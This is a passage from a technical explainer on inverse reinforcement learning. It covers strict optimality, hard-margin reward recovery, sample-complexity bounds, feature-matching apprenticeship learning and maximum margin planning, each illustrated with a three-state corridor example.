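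No problem has the origin in the interior of the hull, because constant rewards always fit. The entries of each F_ai sum to 0, so all the points lie in a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, and their hull has no interior in the full n-dimensional space. In the corridor, the three points form a triangle, which has no volume in three-dimensional space, and the reward (1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to its plane. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) use the same fact to rotate their vectors into n − 1 dimensions, but they do not revisit the classification.

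The classification works if interior and boundary refer to the flat space that the points span, and if it sets degenerate rewards aside.

| Position of the origin | Rewards that make the expert optimal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the hull | Degenerate rewards only | Corridor expert who goes right in states 0 and 2 and left in state 1 |
| On the boundary | Some nondegenerate rewards, all with a tie somewhere | The same expert with a fourth room added |
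| Outside the hull | At least one reward with no ties | Corridor expert who always goes right |

In the first example, going right from state 0 means that state 1 is worth at least as much as state 0. Going left from state 1 means that state 0 is worth at least as much as state 2, and staying in state 2 means that state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1. Together these give

V(1) ≥ V(0) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(1)

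so all three values are equal, and only a constant reward produces equal values. The fourth room makes the difference between the first two rows visible. Suppose that an agent in this room can either stay or walk into state 0, that the expert always walks out, and that nobody can walk back in. A reward of −1 in the fourth room and 0 elsewhere explains why the expert leaves, but the three old states still tie.

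### Experts that no state reward explains strictly

The corridor example generalizes. When the reward depends only on the state, every environment with a choice of actions has some policy that no reward makes strictly optimal.

To see this, take any two actions, "left" and "right", and let D_i be the row of transition probabilities for right in state i minus the row for left. There are n of these vectors, one per state. Each sums to 0, so they all lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions and must be linearly dependent. That is, there are numbers c_i, not all zero, for which

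c_1 D_1 + c_2 D_2 + … + c_n D_n = 0

Consider an expert who goes right where c_i is positive and left where it is negative. The expert's margin over the other action in state i is D_i V or −D_i V, depending on the action chosen. Multiplying each margin by the absolute value of c_i and adding the results therefore gives 0 for every V, so the margins in the states with nonzero c_i can't all be positive. The same is true of the policy that reverses all of these choices. In the corridor the c_i are 1, −1 and 1, and the two policies are right–left–right and left–right–left. Each of the other six deterministic policies is strictly optimal for some reward.

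Whether a strict reward exists does not depend on the discount factor γ. Because V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, an observer can produce any state values V by setting R = (I − γP_a1)V. A strict reward therefore exists exactly when some assignment of values to states makes the expert's action better than every alternative in every state, and γ does not appear in that condition. The discount factor affects only how large the margins are for a given amount of reward.

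An expert with one of these policies may still be rational. It may care about something that a state reward can't express, such as the effort an action takes or the route it follows to a state. It may also be indifferent between actions in some states and break the ties in its own way.

### Rewards that copy the policy

Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state removes the limit completely. The margin then has to include the immediate reward, so it becomes

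[R(i, a1) + γP_a1(i)V] − [R(i, a) + γP_a(i)V]

If the reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other, the expert receives 1 at every step, so every state has value 1/(1 − γ). Because all next states have the same value, the two terms in V cancel and the margin is exactly 1 in every state. In the corridor, where γ = 0.9, the expert's action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and any other action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

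This reward makes any expert strictly optimal in any environment, including the corridor expert who goes right, left and right. The expert's action earns more than even an alternative action with exactly the same effect. An observer can raise the margin to any level by increasing the reward for the expert's actions. The reward passes every test for strict optimality, but it is only a table of the expert's actions.

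This reward therefore has none of the advantages of a reward over a copied policy. In the corridor with a shortcut from state 0 to state 2, an agent trained on it still takes the long way, as would an agent that copied the expert. If the environment gains a new state, the reward contains no information about what to do there.

A strict margin excludes the zero reward, but it can't make the reward informative. Restricting rewards to states does much more to make them informative, because the observer then has to explain many choices with few numbers. However, some experts' behavior is then not strictly optimal under any allowed reward. An observer who suspects that the expert cares about its actions could allow a few action features, such as fuel used per move, without giving every state-action pair its own freely chosen reward.

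### The hard-margin program

When a strict reward does exist, Komanduru and Honorio choose the one with the smallest L1 norm:

minimise ‖R‖₁

subject to F_ai R ≥ 1 for every state i and every alternative action a

This is again a linear program, but the observer no longer has to choose a penalty weight λ or a bound R_max. Komanduru and Honorio describe it as a one-class support vector machine, a method that looks for the surface separating a set of points from the origin by the widest possible gap. The margin is hard, meaning that no point may violate it. If no strict reward exists, the solver reports that the constraints have no solution. In the same situation, Ng and Russell's program still returns an answer, which may be zero or a reward with ties, and the observer has to notice the problem.

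Strict optimality changes the result for the expert who stays in state 0 but goes right in states 1 and 2. Ng and Russell's program with λ = 1 returns (0.8, −1, 1), which leaves staying and going right tied in state 0. The hard-margin program returns (0, −1.9, 0.1), with margins of 1, 1 and 2 in the three states. Under this reward the agent stays in state 0 because the small reward in state 2 doesn't make up for passing through state 1, where the reward is −1.9.

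Komanduru and Honorio call a problem β-strictly separable if some reward of L1 norm 1 gives the expert a margin of at least β > 0 over every alternative in every state. If β is the largest such number, the program's solution has L1 norm exactly 1/β. Dividing the reward that attains β by β gives a reward with norm 1/β and all margins at least 1. No reward with a smaller norm can have margins this large, since scaling it to norm 1 would give margins above β. For the expert who stays in state 0, the norm is 2, so β is 0.5. For the expert who always goes right, the program returns (−0.1, 0, 1), which has norm 1.1, so β is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

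β measures the margin per unit of reward, so rescaling the reward doesn't affect it. A small β means the observer needs large rewards to separate the expert clearly from the alternatives.

### Errors in the reward

A margin protects the expert's policy against small mistakes in the reward, such as those that arise when an observer approximates it with a few features. Suppose the smallest margin is m and the reward in each state changes by at most h. The value of each state under the expert's policy then changes by at most

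h + γh + γ²h + … = h/(1 − γ)

A margin is the difference between two averages of these values, one for the expert's action and one for the alternative. In the worst case the first average falls by h/(1 − γ) and the second rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by 2h/(1 − γ). It stays positive as long as

h < m(1 − γ)/2

If the margin m is positive, the expert's policy remains the only optimal one after any sufficiently small change to the reward. If another action ties with the expert's, m is 0, and an arbitrarily small change can make that action better than the expert's unless the two have identical effects.

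For the reward (0, 0, 1) in the corridor, the smallest margin is 0.9, so the formula allows changes of up to 0.045 per state. The actual limit in the corridor is 0.45, because an agent that goes left once and then follows the expert soon ends up in state 2, so most of the change affects its return and the expert's equally. The formula is exact where a single choice sends the agent permanently to one of two places. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies both m and the permitted change by 10, so the protection is meaningful only relative to the size of the reward.

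### Errors in the transition probabilities

So far the observer has known the transition probabilities. In practice, an observer often has to estimate them by counting where each action leads, and the program then has to use an estimate F̂_ai in place of each vector F_ai. A reward that makes the expert optimal in the estimated environment may not do so in the real one.

Komanduru and Honorio prove that it doesn't fail if the estimates are good enough relative to β. Let ε be the largest error in any entry of any F̂_ai, and let R̂ be the reward that the program returns. The true margin differs from the estimated one by at most ε times the L1 norm of R̂, and the estimated margin is at least 1, so

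F_ai R̂ ≥ 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁

The guarantee now depends on R̂ being small. By definition, some reward of norm 1 has true margins of at least β. Its estimated margins are at least β − ε. If ε is below β, dividing this reward by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies all the estimated constraints and has norm 1/(β − ε). The program returns the smallest reward that satisfies them, so

‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε)

Putting the two inequalities together gives

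F_ai R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε) = (β − 2ε)/(β − ε)

If ε ≤ β/2, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the expert remains optimal in the real environment. If ε < β/2, the right-hand side is above 0 and the expert is strictly optimal. If ε ≤ β/3, the true margins are at least one half.

Ng and Russell penalised the L1 norm to obtain a simple reward. In this proof, a small L1 norm also limits how much the errors in F̂_ai can affect the margins.

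An observer rarely knows β in advance, but can use the first inequality without it. If ‖R̂‖₁ is at most 1/ε, every true margin is at least 0. Komanduru and Honorio suggest checking the norm of the recovered reward in this way, with ε calculated from the number of samples. They ask for a norm well below 1/ε, which leaves room for a positive margin.

### How many samples are enough?

To turn this into a number of samples, Komanduru and Honorio follow the errors from the counts to F̂_ai. An error in the transition matrix affects predictions at every later step, and in their bound the error in a j-step prediction grows in proportion to j. Discounting keeps the total finite. If each transition probability is wrong by at most ε₁, each entry of F̂_ai is wrong by at most

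2ε₁ × ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²

where d is the largest number of states that any single action can lead to. Requiring this to be at most β/2 gives their main result. If the observer estimates each action's transition matrix from N samples, and

N ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the recovered reward makes the expert optimal in the real environment. For a fixed γ and α, N is of order d²/β² × log(nk). The number of states and actions enters directly only through a logarithm, while halving β quadruples the requirement.

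The symbol α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state from the starting state in one step. Requiring it to be positive is a strong assumption. In the corridor, an agent that starts in state 0 can't reach state 2 in one step, so α is 0 and the formula gives no finite number. α is also 0 in any sizeable grid with one starting square. Komanduru and Honorio also give a version of the estimation step for an observer who can start the agent in any state, which avoids the problem.

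The discount factor matters even more. With d = 7 and everything else fixed, including β, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the required number of samples by about 100,000.

As β approaches 0, the number of samples that suffices grows without limit. Komanduru and Honorio take this to mean that a problem with β = 0, in which some reward fits but always with a tie, needs infinitely many samples. The growth doesn't prove this by itself, since a better method might need fewer. Their geometric argument is more convincing. When the origin lies on the boundary of the hull, an arbitrarily small error in the points can put the origin inside or outside the hull. The program may then find no solution, or find a strict reward that exists only because of the error. More data makes the errors smaller but never removes them. However, the argument holds only if transitions are noisy. In an environment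 such as the corridor with a fourth room, where every action has only one possible outcome, an observer who knows this can learn each transition exactly by seeing it once.

### Experiments on random environments

Komanduru and Honorio tested the program on thirty random environments with five states and five actions, and thirty with seven of each. In all of them, γ was 0.1, β was about 0.0032, and the expert chose the first action in every state. With β this small, a reward with margins of 1 has an L1 norm of about 310.

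In these environments each action led to a few states with high probability and to the others with low probability, much like the noisy moves in Ng and Russell's grid. Komanduru and Honorio checked that every environment was strictly separable, so the experiments don't show how often no reward makes a random expert strictly optimal. They estimated the transitions from trajectories with random starting states and random actions, and gave each method the same estimates. A method succeeded if its reward satisfied F_ai R̂ ≥ 0 for all states and actions under the true transitions.

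The hard-margin program's success rate rose with the number of samples and came close to 100%. Ng and Russell's program had a much lower success rate at both sizes. A method based on multiplicative weights, a Bayesian method and a method that models the reward as a Gaussian process also did much worse than the hard-margin program with seven states.

Ties probably explain much of the gap with Ng and Russell's program. The solution to a linear program tends to meet some constraints exactly, which in Ng and Russell's version means a margin of 0. When the estimated margin is 0, the true margin may well be negative, and one negative margin is enough for failure. The hard-margin program requires a margin of at least 1, which leaves room for estimation error. The other three methods have different aims, such as matching the value of the expert's policy or fitting its actions with a probabilistic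 model, so this test doesn't measure how well they achieve them.

The test checks only for weak optimality, so a method that always returned zero would succeed in every trial. The hard-margin program can't return zero or any other constant, but the other methods' success rates may include rewards that don't explain the expert's behavior. Requiring F_ai R̂ > 0 would have tested for strict optimality, which the program was designed to achieve.

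The sample bound is also very loose. With seven states and actions, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible α (1/7), the full formula requires about 1.4 billion samples per action. Dropping the constants leaves d²/β² × log(nk), which is about 19 million. Komanduru and Honorio report that the program reached 100% success shortly after the "sufficient" number of samples. They were presumably using the expression without the constants, since the program should have succeeded by the time it had the number of samples the full formula requires.

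### A lower bound on the data

In their 2021 paper, Komanduru and Honorio study how many samples any method needs. They construct a family of environments with two actions that are hard to tell apart. The expert's action leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n. The other action's probabilities deviate slightly from 1/n, in a different way in each environment. They choose the deviations so that each environment has its own reward that makes the expert optimal there but fails in the others. Finding the right reward is therefore equivalent to identifying the environment.

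Fano's inequality, from information theory, limits how often any method can pick the right candidate when the data carry little information about which one it is. For this family and large n, it shows that any method with fewer than about log n/(n²β²) samples fails at least half the time. The largest β the construction allows is of order n^(−3/2), which makes this threshold of order n log n.

The lower bound also contains 1/β², which supports the claim that the amount of data needed grows without limit as β approaches 0. The two bounds are otherwise far apart, differing by a factor of order n⁴ when an action can lead to any state (d = n). With seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while the upper bound without its constants is 19 million.

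Komanduru and Honorio reran the five-method comparison with seven states. They also compared the hard-margin program with Ng and Russell's in a second case, where β was about 0.0056. (This case has five states according to the text but seven according to the caption.) Every method succeeded less than half the time near or below the lower bound, and success rates began to rise only well above it. These results are consistent with the bound but suggest that the true requirement is considerably higher.

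### The effect of β with continuous states

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), Dexter, Bello and Honorio extend the method to states that can be any number between −1 and 1. They write the reward as a weighted sum of standard functions, such as sines and cosines, and minimise the L1 norm of the weights. A computer can't check a margin at infinitely many points, so they require a margin of at least 1 at a finite set of points, chosen so that every state is within a distance c of one of them.

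The margin can fall between these points. If it changes from state to state at a rate of at most ρ for a reward of norm 1, the permitted error in the estimates drops from β/2 to (β − cρ)/2. A problem with a small β therefore needs better estimates and a finer set of points. It also needs more functions to represent the transitions accurately. For one class of smooth transitions, Dexter and colleagues show that on the order of 1/β³ × log(1/(βδ)) samples are enough, compared with a factor of 1/β² in the finite case.

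Dexter and colleagues measured β by running the program with nearly exact transitions and dividing 1 by the norm of the solution. They then generated several random problems with different values of β and ran 160 trials for each number of samples. β had a large effect on how many samples the program needed, and they conclude that it is a good measure of a problem's difficulty. An observer with a reasonable model of the environment could do the same calculation before collecting more data. A very large norm suggests that the expert's policy is nearly tied with another policy and that small errors may change the answer.

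## What does bounding the reward weights achieve in feature matching?

Requiring a positive margin in every state assumes that the observer knows what the expert would do in every state. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) needs only recorded trajectories and measures margins between whole policies, as Ng and Russell's third algorithm does. But Abbeel and Ng's method aims to find a policy that performs as well as the expert, and the rewards it produces are only a means of finding one.

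### Feature expectations

As in Ng and Russell's algorithms for large state spaces, the reward is a weighted sum of k known features,

R(s) = w·φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and w is the vector of weights. For a driver, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car.

The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is such a sum, with weights w* whose L1 norm is at most 1, but they don't assume that the expert is optimal. The observer estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted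 feature totals over the recorded trajectories.

Suppose that a policy's feature expectations lie within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's. Then for any weights with an L2 norm of at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The true weights meet this condition because a vector's L2 norm never exceeds its L1 norm. An observer who matches the expert's feature expectations therefore matches the expert's performance under the true reward, without knowing that reward.

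### The loop

The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, that maximise t, the expert's smallest margin over the policies found so far.
3. If t is at most ε, stop and return all the policies found.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

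Written out, step 2 is

maximise t

subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

The L2 norm makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine can also solve it, with the expert's feature expectations as one class and those of the policies found so far as the other.

### The norm bound is a ceiling

The condition ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 allows w = 0, which also satisfies every other constraint when t = 0. Maximising t rules out w = 0 only when some other w gives the expert a positive margin over every policy in the collection.

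Like R_max in Ng and Russell's program, the bound on the reward weights w stops the margins from growing without limit. By the same scaling argument, if t is positive, the best w has a length of exactly 1.

Celis (2008), in *Convex Optimization Assignment 4*, proves this for the textbook problem of separating two sets of points by the widest possible gap, and then shows that the bound and the margin can trade places. When t is positive, dividing the constraints by t and writing v for w/t turns the program into

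minimise ‖v‖₂

subject to v·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 1 for every policy j found so far

Since v has length 1/t, the largest margin corresponds to the shortest v. Bounding the weights and maximising the margin is therefore the same as fixing the margin at 1 and minimising the length of the weights. Komanduru and Honorio's hard-margin program has this second form, but it uses a different norm and a different kind of margin.

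The second form rules out w = 0 because it requires a margin of at least 1, and zero weights give a margin of 0. The two forms give different results when no weights separate the expert from the policies found. The fixed-margin program then has no solution, while the bounded program has a best t of 0, which w = 0 attains.

### The corridor from state 0

Give each state of the corridor its own feature and start the agent in state 0. The expert's feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy always goes left, its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0), and the difference between the two is

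(−9, 0.9, 8.1)

With only one rival policy, the best w of length 1 points along this difference, so w is about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The margin t is the length of the difference, about 12.1. In the fixed-margin form, v is about (−0.061, 0.006, 0.055), with length 1/12.1. The expert's policy is the only optimal one for this reward, so the planner returns it in step 4, and t falls to 0 in the next round.

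The shape of the bound affects the resulting weights. Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which keeps each weight between −1 and 1, returns (−1, 1, 1) from the same two policies, so states 1 and 2 tie. Bounding the L1 norm would put all the weight on the largest difference, giving (−1, 0, 0) and the same tie. The L2 bound keeps the weights proportional to the difference, which here separates state 2 from state 1.

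If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), w is still far from it, at an angle of about 48 degrees. Part of this gap is harmless, because adding a constant to all the weights doesn't change any margin. It only uses up length, so the best w has weights that sum to 0. Rescaling w to run from 0 to 1 gives (0, 0.58, 1).

The remaining error can lead an agent to the wrong choice in a new environment. Suppose an agent in state 1 can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to state 2 or state 0 with equal probability. Under the true reward, staying is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 4.5. Under the recovered reward (0, 0.58, 1), staying is worth 5.8 and the gamble only 5.1, so an agent trained on it would stay.

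The error comes from comparing the expert with the always-left policy. That policy never visits state 1 and the expert visits it briefly, so state 1 gets a small positive weight. Starting with a different policy gives different weights.

| First policy | Feature expectations | w | t | w rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | (10, 0, 0) | (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67) | 12.1 | (0, 0.58, 1) |
| Alternates between states 0 and 1 | (5.26, 4.74, 0) | (−0.43, −0.39, 0.82) | 9.9 | (0, 0.03, 1) |
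| Leaves state 0, then alternates between 1 and 2 | (1, 4.74, 4.26) | (0, −0.71, 0.71) | 5.4 | (0.5, 0, 1) |

Every row has the same expert and environment, and the next policy always matches the expert. The second row nearly recovers the true preferences, but an observer who didn't know the true reward would have no reason to trust that row more than the other two.

### Zero returns when the method succeeds

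Once the collection contains a policy with the expert's feature expectations, the expert's margin over that policy is 0 for every w. The smallest margin therefore can't be positive, so the best t is 0 and w = 0 attains it. In the corridor, every other permitted w under which the expert earns at least as much as the always-left policy also attains it. Ng and Russell's third algorithm adds the margins up instead, so the margin over the always-left policy still rules out zero reward.

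t can reach 0 even if no single policy matches the expert. Suppose the expert tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to always go right or always go left. Its feature expectations are (5.5, 0.45, 4.05), halfway between those of the two policies. The first round, with always-left as the rival, gives the same w as before and adds always-right to the collection. Any reward that ranks the expert above one of these policies ranks it below the other, so t is 0.

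In general, t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies found, where a mixture picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. When t is positive, w points from that mixture towards the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) derives this link between margin and distance for the set of all policies, and the same argument works for any collection. A zero reward at the end means that the distance is zero, so there is no direction from the mixture to the expert.

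A final w of zero does no harm, because nobody trains an agent on it. The nonzero weights from earlier rounds have already produced the policies, and the guarantee concerns those policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes w as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. When the policies match the expert on every feature, the classifier has no difference to detect, so zero weight on every feature is correct.

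A reward that stays away from zero can be a worse sign than a zero reward. In the post's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent can't do. The weights may then end up rewarding stars, and an agent trained on them may score very few points even though it could have scored as many as the human.

### The limits of the guarantee

When the loop stops, at least one of the policies found earns no less than the expert's total reward minus ε, whatever the true weights are, but which policy does so depends on those weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person examine the policies and pick a good one, which takes at most k + 1 inspections after discarding redundant policies. Alternatively, the observer can compute and use the mixture nearest to μ_E.

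Arbital objects that the method can never outperform the expert and reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of the mixture, to within ε, but a person who picks one policy from the collection can do better. For the coin-tossing expert and a true reward of (0, 0, 1), the mixture collects 4.05, like the expert, while always going right collects 8.1. Choosing the better policy, however, requires knowledge of the task that the algorithm doesn't have.

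The guarantee also depends on the features. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several policies can share the same feature expectations. If the only feature in the corridor marks state 0, the expert who always goes right is indistinguishable from an agent that leaves state 0 and then alternates between states 1 and 2. If the loop starts with that agent, it stops with t = 0. Under the true reward (0, 0, 1), that agent earns little more than half as much as the expert. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss from missing features is at most proportional to the largest error in any state's reward when the features are used to approximate it. Here that error is large because the features can't represent the reward of state 2.

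None of this protects an observer who wants the reward itself. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover it, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says the same. The observer would have to take w from an earlier round, and the corridor table shows how much that w depends on the starting policy.

### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy. Each round sets

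w = μ_E − μ̄ and t = ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂

and finds an optimal policy for w. It then draws a line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations and moves μ̄ to the point on the line closest to μ_E.

This version doesn't bound the norm of w, because it sets w to the remaining gap between μ̄ and the expert. In the corridor, the first w is (−9, 0.9, 8.1) and the second is exactly (0, 0, 0). When the method takes more rounds, w shrinks towards zero as μ̄ approaches the expert.

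Zahavy and colleagues recognised the procedure as the Frank–Wolfe method, a general algorithm for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and the set contains the feature expectations of all mixtures. The reward w is the negative gradient of that function at μ̄, so it vanishes at the minimum, where the gradient is zero.

When μ_E is estimated from a limited number of trajectories, the estimate may lie outside the set of feature expectations that mixtures of policies can achieve. The weights then converge to the difference between the estimate and the nearest mixture's feature expectations instead of shrinking to zero, so the remaining reward reflects sampling error.

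### How many rounds and trajectories?

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds. The new policy is optimal for w, so it scores at least as well on w as the expert does. Moving towards it therefore shortens the distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor for as long as the distance exceeds ε. The distance can't start above √k/(1 − γ), which limits the number of rounds.

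The observer also needs enough trajectories to estimate μ_E. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy comes within ε of the expert's performance if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Half of ε covers the error in the estimate, and the other half covers the distance that remains when the loop stops. For the corridor with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires at most about 8,500 rounds and about 2,900 trajectories. One new policy and one sufficiently long trajectory are enough, because nothing in the corridor is random.

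Zahavy and colleagues later tightened the bound on rounds by removing the logarithm. They then modified the algorithm so that it can also take weight away from policies that no longer help, which makes the number of rounds grow only with log(1/ε). They do not bound the constant, which depends on the geometry of the set of feature expectations. They also credit Syed and Schapire's method, which forces the weights to sum to one, with making the dependence on k logarithmic.

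Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which takes a lot of computation in large environments, according to *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016). An approximate planner helps only if it is accurate enough. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) proves a bound for both a classical and a quantum version in which the planner's error is subtracted from the factor ε² in the denominator. To get within ε = 0.1 of the expert, the planner's error must therefore be below 0.01.

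### The original experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on 128 × 128 grids with γ = 0.99, where each action had a 30% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave the algorithm one feature per region. In the true reward, each region had a 10% chance of a positive weight. When μ_E was known exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, and the projection method did slightly better.

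They then varied the number of recorded trajectories. The algorithm approached the expert's performance with only a few, far fewer than were needed by a method that copied the expert's action in states it had seen and acted randomly elsewhere. This makes sense because the copying method has to learn an action for each of 16,384 squares, while feature matching has to estimate only 64 numbers. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm, because they scored it by the best policy in its collection under the true reward, and an observer in practice couldn't identify that policy with certainty.

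The second test was a simulated highway. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that tried to hit as many cars as possible. The 15 features described the car's position across the road and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies and picked one for each style.

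Every chosen policy looked like its demonstration. For the style that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the right-lane scores were 0.598 for the demonstrator and 0.604 for the learned policy, and the collision scores were 0 and 0.0001. For the aggressive style, the collision scores were 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the policy. The match was looser elsewhere, with aggressive-style middle-lane scores of 0.467 for the demonstrator and 0.320 for the policy. The experiment had no true reward to measure performance against.

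Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory doesn't guarantee anything about them. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and 0.234 for the aggressive one. In the middle-lane style, the demonstrator never entered the left or right lane or left the road, but the weights were −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for each side of the road. The demonstration gives no reason to rank these four features, since none of them occurred in it. Because w points from the nearest mixture of rival policies to the expert, its entry for a feature absent from the demonstration depends only on how often that feature occurred under the rival policies. The right lane received the lowest weight because the rival policies spent the most time there.

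## How does maximum margin planning treat the zero reward?

Abbeel and Ng cap the length of the weight vector and look for the largest margin, so zero weights are a solution whenever the best margin is 0. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) fix the margins in advance and look for the smallest weights that achieve them. They also require a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration.

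"Maximum Margin Planning" is motivated by route planning for outdoor robots. An engineer can easily draw the route a robot should take across a map, but finds it much harder to choose costs for grass, trees and asphalt that make a planner pick that route.

### A margin that grows with the loss

The observer first chooses a loss L(π), which measures how far a policy π departs from the demonstration. Like a reward, the loss is a sum of numbers, one for each state and action along the way, but these numbers are never negative. For routes, Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the places the planner visits that the teacher did not. They got somewhat better results after smoothing this count so that paths close to the teacher's have a small loss.

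With w for the reward weights and μ for feature expectations, as before, the requirement is

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π), for every policy π

The demonstration must earn more reward than any other policy by a margin equal to that policy's loss, which is small for a near-copy of the demonstration and large for a policy that gets everything wrong. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but the observer needs to check only the one with the largest sum of reward and loss. An ordinary planner can find that policy by using this sum as its reward.

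Among the weights that meet the margin requirement, the program picks those with the smallest L2 norm. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that the size of the weights must be limited because margins grow with it.

Maximum margin planning excludes the zero reward only through its loss. Setting w = 0 reduces the margin constraint to 0 ≥ L(π), which fails if any policy has a positive loss. A constant reward also fails in a discounted MDP, because it gives every policy the same return. If every policy had a loss of 0, zero weights would meet every constraint and have the smallest norm, so the program would return them.

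### Slack puts a price on zero

Few human demonstrations satisfy all of these constraints exactly. Ratliff and colleagues add a slack variable ζ, which lets the demonstration fall short of the required margin at a price:

minimise ζ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

subject to w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

The number λ > 0 sets how heavily the program penalizes large weights relative to slack. With several demonstrations, each has its own environment, loss and slack, and the program averages the slacks or their squares.

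Zero weights are now feasible, and their slack equals the largest loss of any policy. To see what this price means, take any weights w and let π be an optimal policy for them. It earns at least as much reward as the demonstration, so its constraint gives

ζ ≥ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E + L(π) ≥ L(π)

The slack is thus an upper bound on the loss of any policy a planner returns for w. When the reward is zero, a planner may return any policy, including the worst one, so the slack is as large as the worst policy's loss.

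At the optimum, ζ is exactly as large as the constraints require. Substituting that value gives a single objective with no constraints:

c(w) = max over π of [w·μ(π) + L(π)] − w·μ_E + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

This function is convex, and the squared norm ensures that it has only one minimiser.

In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) derive a similar objective in another field. They infer a cost function from an expert's solutions to optimisation problems. When some nonzero cost fits all the data, they pick one as far as possible from the boundary of the set of consistent costs. When no nonzero cost fits, they relax this rule into a loss function that in special cases coincides with the structured support vector machine, the method on which Ratliff and colleagues based theirs.

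### When zero is still the minimiser

Suppose the weights move a small distance ε away from zero in some direction v. If ε is small enough, only the policies with the largest loss, L_max, can attain the maximum in c, so

c(εv) = L_max − ε × (the demonstration's smallest margin over those policies under v) + (λ/2)ε²‖v‖₂²

The middle term is proportional to ε and the last to ε², so the middle term dominates when ε is small. Zero is therefore not the minimiser if, for some v, the demonstration earns more reward than every loss-maximising policy.

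As with the collected policies in Abbeel and Ng's method, such a v exists unless some mixture of the loss-maximising policies has the same feature expectations as the demonstration. Zero is therefore the minimiser exactly when such a mixture exists. This condition doesn't depend on λ or on whether the slack is squared.

Choosing features that carry no information is one way to meet the condition. For example, if the only feature equals 1 in every state, all policies have the same feature expectations, and the program returns zero.

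Conflicting demonstrations can also make the program return the zero reward. Suppose one demonstration in the corridor always goes right from state 0 and another always goes left, and the loss is the discounted count of actions that differ from the demonstrator's. Each demonstration is then the worst policy for the other. Any change in the weights that reduces one slack raises the other by the same amount, so the program returns a reward of exactly zero.

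### The corridor

Now keep only the expert who always goes right, with the same loss. The always-left policy makes a wrong move at every step, so its loss is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As in Abbeel and Ng's first round, the expert's feature expectations differ from this policy's by

Δ = (−9, 0.9, 8.1)

and the squared length of Δ is 147.4. If always-left is the only rival, the best w must be a multiple aΔ, because any other component would lengthen w without widening the margin. The objective becomes

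max(0, 10 − 147.4a) + (λ/2) × 147.4a²

While some slack remains, the slope in a is 147.4(λa − 1), which reaches 0 at a = 1/λ. Once a reaches 10/147.4 no slack is left, and a larger a only adds to the penalty. The solution is

w = Δ × the smaller of 1/λ and 10/147.4

For λ up to 14.7, w is (−0.61, 0.06, 0.55) and the expert has the full margin of 10. At λ = 100, w is (−0.09, 0.009, 0.081) and the slack is about 8.5. The weights keep shrinking as λ increases, but no finite λ makes them zero.

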